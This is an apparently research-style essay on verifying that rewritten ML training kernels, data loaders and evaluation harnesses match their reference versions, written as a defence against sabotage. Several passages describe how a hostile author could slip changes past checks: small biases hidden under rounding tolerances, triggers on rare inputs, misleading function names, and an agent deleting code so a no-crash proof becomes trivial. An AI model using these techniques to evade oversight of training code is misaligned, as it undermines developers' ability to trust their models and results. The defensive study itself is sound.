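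Volta treats conversion between number widths as having no effect. Judging from its design, if a kernel using the simple update rule θ − η · g were changed to round each new weight to bfloat16, Volta would derive the same formula for both versions and accept the change. But a model trained with the changed kernel could stop learning. Dirigo and TrainVerify have the same kind of gap.

Exact arithmetic also hides the removal of code that exists only to control rounding. *Automatic Verification of Floating-Point Accumulation Networks* (2025) describes a method, used in Python's built-in sum function, that keeps a running correction alongside the total. Applied in 32 bits to 10⁸ + 1 − 10⁸, it works like this:

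| Step | Total | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Start with 10⁸ | 10⁸ | 0 |
| Add 1 | 10⁸ | 1 |
| Subtract 10⁸ | 0 | 1 |

Adding the correction to the total gives 1, the right answer. In exact arithmetic the correction is always zero, so a checker for real-number equivalence would accept a version that leaves it out.

### Putting rounding into the specification

One remedy is to include number formats and rounding points in the specification. Suppose the reference program computes θ − η · g and the changed one computes R(θ − η · g), where R rounds its input to bfloat16. If the checker keeps R in its formulas, the two programs no longer match, and a weight of 1 with an update of 0.001 is a counterexample.

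A checker can't do this for every addition, though, because it would reject almost every reordered sum. It could instead record where a program converts between formats and which format it uses for each running total, and treat the additions in between as exact. Two programs that pass might still give results that differ in the last few digits, but the checker would catch a loss of precision like the one in the bfloat16 example. This compromise is an inference from how the checkers work.

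Real chips do not always follow the standard rules for rounding. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) models NVIDIA's tensor cores, the parts of a GPU that multiply small matrices. Its solver confirmed that tensor cores skip an adjustment that the standard requires after every addition, and proved that adding five terms at once needs exactly three extra bits of storage. A specification could therefore include the chip's rounding, but someone would have to repeat the work for each new kind of chip.

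### Proving a limit on the error

Another option is to prove that rounding can never change the result by more than a set amount. For a sum of n numbers, the standard bound is approximately

error ≤ d · u · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

Here d is the largest number of additions any one input passes through, and u is the largest relative error from a single rounding. In the 32-bit format u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006.

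The bound depends on the order of the additions. For 4,096 numbers between −1 and 1, adding them one after another gives d = 4,095 and a bound of about 1, while adding them in pairs gives d = 12 and a bound of about 0.003. The bound also depends on the number format, because u is 65,536 times larger in bfloat16 than in float32. A check based on such bounds could therefore catch a loss of precision that a check for real-number equivalence would miss.

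However, the bound is often far larger than the actual error. For (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸, the bound is about 24, but the actual error is 1, because the computed answer is 0 instead of 1. Driscoll and colleagues argue that worst-case bounds for reordered sums are huge on contrived inputs and give little useful information. A loose bound would also let a hostile author's deliberate errors pass if they were smaller than the bound. Restricting the inputs to a narrow range tightens the bound, but someone then has to show that real inputs stay within that range.

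Calculating d requires knowing the order of the additions, which isn't public for closed libraries. A tool called FPRev can work it out from compiled programs. *A Second-Moment Theory for Floating-Point Reduction Trees* (2026) uses the order to predict the typical size of the error, and tests this on the sum function in NumPy, a standard Python library. Such predictions should be closer than a worst-case bound to the errors engineers see, but they describe typical inputs, and a saboteur can look for unusual ones.

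Yang and colleagues use rounding to work out the order of the additions. They set all the numbers in a sum to zero except a tiny number r, a large number L and its negative, −L. If the program adds r to L first, rounding removes r, as it did the 1 next to 10⁸, and the result is 0. If L and −L cancel first, the result is r.

In one test on cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed library for matrix multiplication, they put r at the start of a sum of 576 products and moved the pair L, −L along it. The result was 0 until the pair reached position 192. It was r from there on, except at position 383, where it was 0 again because L and −L were in different groups. This showed that cuBLAS had added the products in three groups of 192 and then combined the totals.

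### A bug that looks like rounding

Yang and colleagues used these probes to write their own version of cuBLAS's matrix multiplication. On one type of GPU, their version gave the same bits as cuBLAS for 110,753 of 110,813 randomly chosen matrix sizes. The other 60 sizes exposed a bug in cuBLAS.

In those cases cuBLAS leaves out the last few terms of a sum. For example, it divides a sum of 8,648 products among nine groups of threads, each of which handles 15 batches of 64 products. Together the groups handle 9 × 15 × 64 = 8,640 products and miss the last 8. If every product is 1, the result is 8,640 instead of 8,648, an error of 0.09% that would pass a tolerance of 1%. The error would be easier to see with random positive and negative inputs, since the missing terms would then typically be about 3% of the size of the result.

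Rounding can hide the bug. When there are 57,608 products and each is 1, the correct sum is 57,608 and the faulty one is 57,600. The 16-bit format fp16 can't represent 57,608, so it is rounded to 57,600 and both programs give the same output.

PyTorch's ordinary matrix multiplication doesn't reach the faulty code, but programs that call the library directly can. Yang and colleagues noticed the bug because they required every bit to match. An equivalence checker that assumes the library multiplies matrices correctly would miss it.

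### How small differences grow during training

Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a rounding difference in one step affects all later ones. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by training a model with 8 billion parameters, using a 4-bit number format called MXFP4. They trained it for 200 steps on an AMD GPU and on an NVIDIA GPU, with the same starting weights and data, using kernels from each manufacturer.

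The losses differed from the first step onward. The median difference was 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on computer code, and the largest were 13% and 20%. The gaps are this large partly because of the 4-bit format. When Rhyner and colleagues split the model across four GPUs instead of two, 18 times as many predicted tokens changed in MXFP4 as in bfloat16. Still, a check that compared losses across the two makes of GPU would have to tolerate these gaps.

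Rounding differences can also ruin a run even when every program is correct. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the model's answers and another recomputes their probabilities to update the weights. If the two round differently, the update is based on slightly wrong probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems with this mismatch uncorrected, and its reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the two programs produced identical bits, or when the training formula corrected for their differences.

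Running both versions at higher precision can help tell rounding from a fault. Differences caused by rounding should shrink, while those caused by a wrong formula should remain. But if the fault is a loss of precision, as in the bfloat16 example, higher precision may remove the difference, and the test would wrongly classify the fault as harmless.

Repeating a comparison over many steps also helps. If each step adds a random error of size s, the errors partly cancel, and after T steps their total is about s · √T. A deliberate push of size b in the same direction at every step adds up to b · T. After 10,000 steps, the random errors total about 100 · s, and a push of s/100 per step adds up to the same amount.

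Plumbline's single-step limit would miss such a push. Averaging the differences from 100 steps reduces the random part tenfold, so a steady push as large as the noise would stand out. A push of s/100 would take far more comparisons to find. These estimates are rough inferences, because errors in real training interact and rounding in untampered code can also be biased in one direction.

### Making every run reproducible

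The strictest approach is to remove the differences, so that the same calculation always gives the same bits. Ordinary systems fall well short of this. Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request to a language model 1,000 times, with settings that should always produce the same answer, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

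Thinking Machines Lab found that the main cause of this was the server grouping requests into batches, not threads finishing in an unpredictable order, as many people had thought. Kernels split their sums differently for different batch sizes, so an answer could depend on how many other people were using the server. The lab fixed this with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the later adoption of the same kernels in SGLang, another system for running language models.

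The kernels were slower. A test that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version and 42 with an improved one. Matrix multiplication alone lost about 20% of its speed compared with cuBLAS. Thinking Machines Lab had put little effort into optimizing these kernels, and later work suggests that a fixed order can reduce speed much less. Yang and colleagues changed a compiler so that it always adds numbers in the same balanced pattern, and 19 of their 27 test results were within 10% of the speed reached when the order was not fixed.

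When attention computes gradients, many threads often add to the same total in whatever order they finish. This problem arises in training but not in running a finished model. According to Yang and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek solved it for its V4 model by giving each processor on the GPU its own total and adding those totals in a fixed order. DeepSeek also replaced cuBLAS with its own library, which it says is at least as fast as the usual method in most major cases.

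Rhyner and colleagues compared the reported overheads of several reproducible systems. The figures come from different models and baselines, so they are only roughly comparable.

| What can change without changing the bits | Running time compared with ordinary execution |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same run repeated on the same set-up) | 1.02 times |
| Batch size, inference only | 1.6 to 2.1 times |
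| Batch size and the tensor-parallel split | 1.2 to 1.6 times |
| Type of GPU, in training | 5.2 to 6.8 times |
| GPU manufacturer and the division of work, in 4-bit training (CertiSum) | 1.1 to 1.6 times |

A fixed order of addition isn't enough to get the same bits on different manufacturers' chips, because the chips round low-precision results differently. CertiSum, built by Rhyner and colleagues, avoids the problem by leaving the large sums unrounded until the end. MXFP4 stores numbers in blocks of 32 that share a scale, and every number in a block is a common unit multiplied by a whole number from −12 to 12. The product of two of these whole numbers is at most 144. If all the blocks have the same scale, a sum of 4,096 products can't exceed 4,096 × 144 = 589,824 units. The 32-bit format can store every whole number up to 2²⁴, about 16.8 million, so none of the additions need rounding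 and their order doesn't matter.

When the scales differ, the whole numbers can be much larger. CertiSum therefore computes an upper limit on the total size of the products. If the limit is below 2²⁴, the fast result is certain to be exact. Otherwise, CertiSum recomputes the sum with a slower exact method. On web text, 24 bits were enough for 99.2% of the matrix multiplication outputs. For attention and most gradient calculations, CertiSum uses the exact method from the start, because the limit would rarely be below 2²⁴.

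Over 200 steps, CertiSum gave identical losses, weights and optimizer states on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. It also gave identical results when Rhyner and colleagues changed the number of GPUs and the division of work four times during a run. The extra time in the table is relative to the same system without exact sums. On larger inputs, CertiSum was still as fast as ordinary bfloat16 training or up to 1.24 times faster. The results cover models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on at most four GPUs, so the overhead for a frontier run is unknown.

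Reproducible execution helps against sabotage by removing the tolerance that could conceal a small change. If an honest change must reproduce the reference program's results bit for bit, the comparison exposes even a tiny, consistent bias in the gradient at the first step that includes it. But the comparison still tests only particular data, so it can miss a change that acts only on rare inputs.

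Exact sums could also make proofs stronger. If the additions involve no rounding, a proof that two sums are equal in real-number arithmetic also shows that they give the same bits, provided that both programs round their inputs and final results in the same way. A checker could then accept any reordering of the additions and still account for rounding. This is an inference and applies only to sums, so exponentials, square roots and other operations would still need to follow identical rounding rules in both programs.

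## Data loaders and evaluation harnesses

Data loaders and evaluation harnesses mostly handle text, files and whole numbers, so rounding rarely matters. They are still hard to check because their results depend on more than their inputs. A loader draws random numbers, splits its work among several processes and keeps track of its position in the data. A harness depends on a model whose outputs can change from one run to the next.

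A PyTorch user described one consequence in a forum thread, *Large differences in training runs depending on worker number*. The user trained on the same data with 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 workers, the background processes that prepare batches, and got very different results. They had fixed the random seeds everywhere except in the workers. A seed is the number a program generates its random numbers from, so the same seed should always give the same sequence.

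Even that holds only within one library. *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026) compares random number generators that start from the same internal state. PyTorch started with the second of NumPy's 32-bit integers, and Python's own module started with the third. The libraries apparently use the same stream of random bits at different rates. Replacing one library with another can therefore reshuffle a whole dataset, even if the seed and the rest of the code stay the same.

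### A loader as a pure function

Engineers can make a loader much easier to check by writing its core as a pure function, which depends only on its arguments and changes nothing else:

batch = L(D, s, t, m)

Here D is the dataset, s the seed, t the training step and m the number of the machine that will receive the batch. A thin outer layer reads the files, passes their contents to L and sends the result to the GPU. L then has a definite input and output, like a kernel, and the outer layer can be short enough for a person to review. The outer layer should also compare a fingerprint of the files with an approved one, because a proof about L does not establish that it receives the approved dataset.

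Suppose the dataset has eight documents, numbered 0 to 7, and the seed puts them in the order 5, 2, 7, 0, 3, 6, 1, 4. Two machines each take two documents per step. With M machines and B documents per machine, the j-th document in a batch comes from position

p = (t · M + m) · B + j

where t, m and j all start at 0. At step 0, machine 0 gets documents 5 and 2 and machine 1 gets 7 and 0. At step 1 they get 3 and 6, and 1 and 4.

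Suppose a rewrite uses (t + m) · B + j instead. The two formulas agree for both machines at step 0, so a test of the first batches would pass. At step 1, machine 0 gets documents 7 and 0, which machine 1 has already used, and neither machine has reached documents 1 or 4. An SMT solver would find this error quickly, because with M and B fixed both formulas involve only addition and multiplication by constants. It could also prove that the correct formula uses every position exactly once.

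A pure loader has practical advantages too. After a crash at step 1,000, it can compute the next batch directly, whereas a loader that stores its position might skip or repeat data. The number of workers isn't an argument of L, so it can't affect the batch. A workaround in the forum thread uses the same idea, making the random numbers for an item depend on the item rather than on the worker that handles it.

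*Match One, Learn with Graph* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in images, describes ordinary training code that gives process number r the seed s + r and passes the number of the current epoch (one pass through the data) to the shuffling code. This makes the shuffling repeatable, but only with the same number of GPUs and the same software.

### Three standards for the same data

Suppose the reference loader shuffles items 1 to 4 and produces 3, 1, 4, 2 for seed 7. An equivalence check could require a new loader to produce the same sequence as the reference loader for every seed, or only the same items in any order. It could also require each order to be as likely as it is with the reference loader when the seed is picked at random.

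| New loader | Same sequence | Same items, any order | Same distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster code that gives 3, 1, 4, 2 for seed 7 and matches on every other seed | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A fair shuffle with another random generator, giving 2, 4, 1, 3 for seed 7 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Always 1, 2, 3, 4 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Four draws that can repeat an item, giving 3, 1, 4, 4 for seed 7 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

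Requiring only that the data loader return the same items catches lost and repeated data but lets the code's author choose the order. This is too weak, because order alone can change a trained model. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) reports worse performance after reshuffling the same data, and *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) reports that hostile orderings can sharply lower accuracy.

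The distribution is harder to check, because no single output can violate it. For a shuffle, though, a checker can count the possible sequences of random choices and compare that number with the number of possible orders. A common mistake when shuffling four items is to swap each position in turn with one chosen from all four. That gives 4⁴ = 256 equally likely sequences of choices for 24 possible orders. Since 256 isn't a multiple of 24, some orders must be more likely than others. The correct method chooses from four positions, then three, then two, which gives 24 sequences, one for each order.

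This argument assumes perfectly random choices, which a real generator can't provide. A 32-bit seed allows at most 4.3 billion different orders, but 13 items can be ordered in 6.2 billion ways. So a proof has to cover the shuffle and leave the quality of the generator as an assumption.

Even if a loader has the right distribution, someone could also try thousands of seeds and keep the one whose order they like. If the author may be hostile, someone else should draw the seed after the code is final. For most changes, it is simpler to require the new loader to produce the same sequence as the old one. This is also easier to check, and an honest author who only wants a faster loader has little reason to change the order.

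### Workers with identical random numbers

A well-known accident shows why a specification has to cover all workers together. Many projects use NumPy to alter training images at random, for example by flipping half of them, to add variety. PyTorch can start its workers by copying the main process, and each copy included the current state of NumPy's random number generator. PyTorch reseeded its own generator and Python's in each worker, but not NumPy's, so every worker drew the same NumPy numbers.

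If two workers each flip an image with probability 1/2 and their choices are independent, there are four outcomes, each with probability 1/4. With the bug, either both workers flip or neither does, each with probability 1/2. Each worker still flips half its images, so a test that checked only one worker, or only counted flips, would pass. The images look normal and training continues, but the data is less varied than the engineers intended.

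Tanel Pärnamaa, who publicized the bug in 2021, searched public code for projects that combined NumPy's random number generator with several workers. More than 95% of those that could be analysed had the bug, yet few people had noticed it.

PyTorch's current worker code (*Source code for torch.utils.data._utils.worker*) gives each worker its own NumPy seed by mixing a base seed with the worker's number. An equivalence check could have caught the original bug by comparing the loader with two workers to the same loader with none. The same comparison should expose deliberate changes of this type, although this is an inference.

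### Keeping content out of the order

Noninterference is the property that one part of a program or its data cannot influence another. Security engineers use it to show, for example, that a program's public output doesn't depend on a secret. For a loader, the order of the data may depend on the seed and the dataset's length, but never on what the documents contain. For all seeds s and all datasets D and D′ of the same length,

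order(D, s) = order(D′, s)

An equivalence checker can test whether a loader's ordering depends on the contents of the documents by comparing the loader with itself. It runs the code symbolically on two datasets of equal length but unrelated contents, and uses a solver to check whether the orders can differ. If the loader moved every document containing a certain word to the end, the solver would return two datasets as a counterexample, one with the word and one without. The check needs no reference program, so it also works for a new loader.

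An even simpler way to get the same guarantee is to give the function that chooses the order only the seed and the dataset's length. If the function also has no access to files, the network or shared memory, the order can't depend on the data's content.

Some legitimate loaders break this rule. Many put documents of similar length together to waste less space in each batch, and some teams sort their data by difficulty. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), for instance, compares random order with three orders based on linguistic scores. For these loaders, the specification can allow the lengths or scores as extra arguments and exclude everything else. Whoever computes the scores then has some control over the order, so the scoring code needs its own check.

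A loader can satisfy noninterference and still use an unfair order. For example, a loader that always returns the order 1, 2, 3, 4 satisfies it, but an author who controls how the documents are stored could then control the order of training. A loader therefore needs to meet one of the standards above as well as noninterference.

### Tokens and loss masks

A tokenizer turns text into tokens, and a common test is to turn the tokens back into text and check that it matches the original. This test is weak because it compares only the text, while equivalence requires the same tokens. The word "the" might be one token, or three tokens for its letters, and both versions turn back into "the". A tokenizer that split every word into letters would pass, but the model would train on much longer sequences of unfamiliar tokens.

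Texts can have any length, so a proof may cover only those up to a maximum length. Loaders have an advantage over kernels here because engineers usually know the whole dataset before training starts. They can run the old and new tokenizers on every document in it and compare the results, so even a trigger in a single document would show up.

A hostile tokenizer might behave differently during the comparison than during training, for example by checking the date. Training directly on the output stored during the comparison removes this risk, because the new code doesn't run again. The same approach works for filters and other steps that handle each document once, but not for data that the model generates during training, as in reinforcement learning, because those inputs don't exist in advance.

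Loss masks are easier to specify. A mask is a list of ones and zeros that determines which tokens count towards the loss. When a company trains a model to answer questions, usually only the tokens of the answer should count. Take a question of three tokens followed by a one-token answer and a marker that ends it:

| | Question | Question | Question | Answer | End marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
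| Correct mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mask shifted by one | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the shifted mask, the model learns to predict the end of the question but not when to stop answering. The mask has the right length and the right number of ones, so the loss is still averaged correctly. A checker could catch the shift with a one-line rule: a token's mask is 1 exactly when the token belongs to the answer. Because the rule involves only positions and comparisons, a solver can check it for every arrangement of questions and answers up to a chosen length.

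### Filters, queries and dataframes

Engineers often select training documents with a database query or a dataframe, which is a table held in memory. Database researchers have studied query equivalence for decades because databases rewrite queries to make them faster. In 1977 Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin showed that a program can always decide whether two queries are equivalent if the queries only pick rows by matching values, combine tables and choose columns. No program can decide this for all of SQL, the standard query language. Checkers therefore prove equivalence for restricted kinds of query, or search for small tables on which two queries give different results. Cosette, a research tool for SQL, does both.

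Chandra and Merlin's result doesn't account for duplicates, which matter in training because a model learns more from a document that appears twice in its data. Suppose a rewrite joins the table of documents to a table of licences to keep only documents with a licence. A document with two licence records then appears twice in the output. The checker has to count duplicates, because otherwise it would treat this output as the same as the original's.

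Missing values cause subtler trouble. Suppose a filter keeps documents whose toxicity score is below 0.5, and someone rewrites the condition "score < 0.5" as "not (score ≥ 0.5)". For ordinary numbers the two conditions are the same. For a document without a score, the result depends on the software:

| | score < 0.5 | not (score ≥ 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| SQL | Drops the document | Drops the document |
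| pandas, with an ordinary numeric column | Drops the document | Keeps the document |

In SQL, comparing a missing value gives "unknown", and the opposite of unknown is still unknown, so the filter drops the document either way. In pandas, Python's most widely used dataframe library, the comparison gives "false", and the opposite of false is true. The rewrite is correct in SQL, but in pandas it lets every unscored document past the filter. A checker built for one system would give the wrong result for this rewrite in the other.

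The order of steps can matter too. Suppose a pipeline keeps only the first document from each web address and also removes short documents, and one address has a short document followed by a long one. If the pipeline removes duplicates first, it keeps the short document and then removes it for its length, so nothing from that address remains. If it removes short documents first, the long one remains. Two filters that check each document separately can always run in either order with the same result.

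Dataframe code is harder to check than a query partly because it can call any Python function. A checker can treat such a function as a black box, assuming only that the same input always gives the same output. That is enough to prove that two row-by-row filters can swap places, but not to check a change inside the function or to handle a function that reads a clock or a file.

### Scoring apart from running the model

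A harness does two jobs that engineers can separate. One part runs the model on the test tasks and stores a transcript of each attempt, with the model's answers, the tools it used and how the attempt ended. Models, networks and time limits make this part unpredictable. The other part reads the transcripts and computes the score, which can be a pure function:

score = S(transcripts, correct answers)

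Even a very simple scoring function can hide an important decision. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and runs out of time on the other 20. If r, w and u are the numbers of right, wrong and unfinished tasks, two plausible formulas are

r / (r + w + u) = 60 / 100 = 60%

r / (r + w) = 60 / 80 = 75%

The formulas agree whenever every task finishes, so a test without time-outs would not reveal the difference. A solver would immediately find a counterexample, such as one right answer and one time-out, which scores 50% under the first formula and 100% under the second. If every task times out, the second formula divides zero by zero, and the score depends on how the code handles that case.

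The choice of formula can also change which model ranks higher. A rival that gets 70 tasks right and 30 wrong scores 70% under both formulas, so it beats the first model under one and loses under the other. Because either formula can be reasonable, an equivalence checker can determine only that the formula has changed, not which version is right.

Noninterference is also useful here. The score for a transcript shouldn't depend on the name of the model that produced it, the date or other models' results. A checker can compare the scoring function with itself on two sets of transcripts that differ only in the model's name. It may be simpler to remove the name before scoring, though a transcript may still contain clues to which model wrote it.

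Some harnesses use a language model to grade answers, and its grades can vary between runs. The harness can store the grades with the transcript and treat them as inputs. Equivalence checking can then verify the arithmetic that combines the grades, but not the grades themselves.

### Replaying stored transcripts

When someone changes the scoring code, the easiest check is to run the old and new versions on transcripts from earlier evaluations and compare the score for each task. Comparing only the averages can hide changes, because one task wrongly marked right can cancel out another wrongly marked wrong. If every task's score matches, the new version would have left all those earlier results unchanged, and those transcripts need no further testing.

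But future models may write answers unlike any in storage. Suppose the correct answer to a task is 12. The old scorer takes the last number in the model's answer and the new one takes the first. If earlier models wrote only "12", replaying their stored answers shows no difference. A later model might write "3 × 4 = 12", which the old scorer marks right and the new one marks wrong because it reads 3. A proof would cover every possible answer up to the proof's length limit, including this one.

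A middle course is to keep the old scorer and run both versions on each new transcript. Any disagreement stops the evaluation until a person reviews it. This requires no proof and catches a difference before anyone relies on the score. It would also protect the rewards in reinforcement learning, if scoring takes little enough compute to do twice. It is weaker than a proof in one respect, because a hostile author could cause disagreements on purpose so that people stop taking them seriously. The two versions must also run separately so that the new code can't alter the old code's result.

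Replay can cover much of the code that runs the model, too. Engineers store the model's replies and feed them to the old and new versions of the harness in place of a live model. Both versions should send the same instructions, offer the same tools and stop at the same point. This would expose a changed instruction or a missing tool, but not a time limit made effectively shorter by slower new code, since stored replies arrive immediately.

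### Errors that were in the reference

None of these comparisons would have detected certain recently documented errors in evaluations. The SWE-Bench benchmark has AI systems fix real problems in open-source software and uses each project's own tests to judge the fixes. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, cite UTBoost, a 2025 project that used a language model to write additional tests. These exposed 92 faulty fixes that the original tests had accepted, and the weak tests had inflated scores on the public leaderboard by 6 to 7 percentage points.

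Also in 2025, Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues pointed out that τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, counted empty responses as successes in some tasks where the right outcome was to change nothing.

Both faults were in the original benchmarks, so a rewritten harness proved equivalent to the original would still have given wrong scores. A specification that doesn't come from the old code can catch such faults. Amrollahi and colleagues wrote formal specifications for the code behind six SWE-Bench bugs, and each one distinguished the faulty code from the corrected code where the project's tests could not. For a harness, even a few simple rules would help, such as giving no points for an empty response on a task that requires an action.

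### Proofs about ordinary software

Until recently, few teams tried to prove properties of ordinary software because it took so much expert work. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel that took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a startup that builds verification tools, published machine-checked proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes them as proofs of security properties in the libraries' compiled code. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks.

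The proofs start from existing fuzz tests, which are short programs that feed random bytes to a library to see whether it crashes. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the method:

1. Compile the library and its fuzz test into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor, with extra checks that turn memory errors into crashes.
2. Combine this program with a formal model of the processor and of the Linux operating system, and generate the claim that the program never crashes.
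3. Have a Claude agent write a proof in Rocq, a language for machine-checkable proofs.
4. Check the proof with Rocq's own small checker.

If the agent finds a real bug, it corrects the library and proves the claim for the corrected version. An agent could also make the proof easy by deleting so much of the program that nothing is left to crash. To discourage this, the project penalized changes to the code, logged and audited them, and gave the agent extra credit for proving which inputs each change affected. Such a proof is close to equivalence checking, since it shows that the old and new versions agree on all other inputs.

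The project covers 239 fuzz tests. Each proof shows that the program ends normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, without a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition the code checks as it runs). The programs run on a single thread with a fixed amount of memory. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq. One program of 18,000 processor instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Rocq checks the proofs, so nobody has to read them.

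The 64-megabyte limit is ample for most documents but far too small for a training dataset, so it would suit a function that tokenizes or filters one document at a time. A separate proof could cover the order of the documents, which depends only on whole numbers.

The property itself is a bigger limitation. A loader that always returned the same document would never crash, and neither would a scorer that gave every model 100%. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) makes the general point that logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely cause failures that automated tools detect. Most harmful changes to a loader or scorer would probably be logic bugs.

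However, the method can prove more than the absence of crashes, because a failed assertion counts as a crash. Some of the fuzz tests assert that data is unchanged after being compressed and decompressed, so the proof covers that too. An engineer could write a test asserting that a reference tokenizer and a rewritten one produce identical outputs from the same bytes. Proving that this test never fails would prove the two equivalent for every input up to 64 MB. This is an inference from how the method works, and comparing two whole programs could make the proof much harder.

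### One sequence of calls

Lim and colleagues object that a fuzz test usually calls a library in one fixed way, so a proof about the test gives little assurance about other uses. Their example is a library that reads data in pieces, as a data loader does. Suppose a file has 64 bytes and a program requests 40 bytes twice. After the first request, 24 bytes remain, so the second should return 24. But the library limits each request to the size of the whole file instead of the number of bytes remaining. The second request therefore copies 40 bytes starting at position 40 and reads 16 bytes past the end of the file.

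The fuzz test opens the file, reads once and closes it. A first read always starts at position 0, where the file size equals the number of bytes left, so the proof succeeds even though the library is faulty. A hostile author who knew that the specification covered only one call could put a defect in a later one. Lim and colleagues did not study hostile authors, so this too is an inference.

They propose tests that turn the input bytes into any permitted sequence of calls, so that one proof covers every legitimate use. They have released such tests for 29 libraries as open challenges, because a proof must handle arbitrarily long sequences and any state the library keeps between calls. This problem mostly disappears for a loader written as a pure function, since each batch takes one call and no state carries over to the next.

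### The distance to a real loader

Most data loaders and harnesses are written in Python and run several processes, while the 239 proofs cover single-threaded compiled code. OpenNET describes two further results that narrow this gap. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, meets its published standard. The proof shows that the library produces correct results, not just that it doesn't crash, which is relevant because loaders often read compressed files.

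Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of how Python should behave. On more than 1.7 million random programs, it agreed with the standard interpreter 99.95% of the time. According to OpenNET, the roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases. A loader written in that part of Python could run on the proved interpreter, though a hostile author might try to exploit the edge cases. Proofs about concurrent code are also possible. Other researchers have proved properties of xv6, a small teaching operating system, that hold on eight processor cores through interrupts and power failures.

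The closest commercial example is a parser, a program that turns raw data into structured records. According to VentureBeat, a customer gave Theorem a 1,500-page specification and an unreliable old program that handled 10 megabits per second. Theorem's system wrote 16,000 lines of new code that handle 1 gigabit per second. The customer put the code into service without reading it, relying instead on a few hundred lines of executable specification and a check that the code was equivalent to them. This is the company's own account, and it is unclear whether the check was a proof or a large number of tests. Still, a person can carefully review a few hundred lines of specification, which is hardly possible with 16,000 lines of code.

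None of these projects verified a production data loader or evaluation harness, and perhaps nobody has yet. The main obstacle now seems to be preparing the code rather than writing the proofs. Somebody would have to rewrite the code as pure functions and state precisely what it should do, and teams that change their data pipeline every week may see little reason to.

### Asking a language model instead

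An easier option is to ask a language model whether two programs are equivalent. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) gave an AI agent 20 such questions, and it got eight wrong.

In one case, the original code ran a step if has_value() was true, and the new code ran it if IsEmpty() was false. The agent declared the two equivalent because functions with those names are normally opposites. In this code they were not, and the agent repeated the mistake even after seeing both definitions. This example was not sabotage, but a saboteur could choose names to encourage this kind of error.

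Sistla and colleagues then added a formal step. A language model turned the agent's explanation into a list of logical facts, and a separate program checked whether the conclusion followed from them. This caught six of the eight wrong answers. But the step didn't check whether the facts were true of the code, so an explanation could pass and still describe the code wrongly.

The study used only twenty questions, and its Gemini models are now old. Current models would surely do better. Even so, a model's opinion is useful mainly for deciding which changes to examine first, because it comes with nothing that another program can check.

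Asking a model for a proof avoids that weakness, but models can fail to find one. Amrollahi and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 to write 189 small functions and prove them correct in Lean. Claude proved 29 and GPT-5.1 proved 35. For more than half of the functions, the code passed its tests but the model found neither a proof nor a counterexample in 50 attempts at each. On a harder set of 153 tasks, each model proved one. These rates are already out of date, because later models with much larger budgets wrote the proofs for the 123 libraries within the same year. A failed attempt leaves the change unapproved, which is safer than a wrong opinion that can let it through.

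## Changes that are meant to alter behaviour

A company that adds a term to the loss, switches optimizers or buys a new dataset wants the resulting model to be different. An equivalence checker would correctly report that the old and new programs differ, but the company already knows that. The old program can't fully specify how the new one should behave, but it can still specify everything that the change should leave alone.

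### How many changes preserve behaviour

A refactoring reorganizes code without changing what it does, so it suits equivalence checking as well as an optimization does. The available figures give only a rough upper limit on how common pure refactorings are. In *Detecting Refactoring Commits in Machine Learning Python Projects*, Noei, Li and Zou (2024) automatically labelled about 499,000 commits (saved sets of changes) from 199 projects and marked 31% as containing a refactoring. Two people who read 383 of the commits found refactorings in 20%. That gap is too wide to be chance in a random sample of that size, so the true share is uncertain. Both figures also include commits that refactor some code and add a feature.

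AI agents mix refactoring with other work too. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Refactoring*, studied 14,998 commits that coding agents made to Java projects. The agents gave refactoring as a purpose for 26.1% of the commits, but over a third of the 51,412 individual refactorings were in the other commits.

Bhatia and colleagues (2022) sorted 917 commits to machine-learning research code by type. Several of the types they added for machine learning are meant to change results, such as tuning parameters, changing the model's structure and processing the data differently. Speeding up the pipeline was one of the few that should leave results unchanged. Lahiri, McMillan and colleagues (2013) write in *Differential Assertion Checking* that most software changes alter behaviour somewhat, including some that developers call refactorings. Equivalence checking alone would therefore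 probably cover fewer than a third of commits to machine-learning code.

### Proving a relation instead of equality

Relational verification proves that a chosen relation holds between two programs. Equality is the simplest such relation, but it could also be "the new result is the old result plus 3". The usual notation is the relational Hoare triple, which comes from Benton (2004), in *Simple Relational Correctness Proofs for Static Analyses and Program Transformations*. In plain symbols it is

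{ P } f ~ g { Q }

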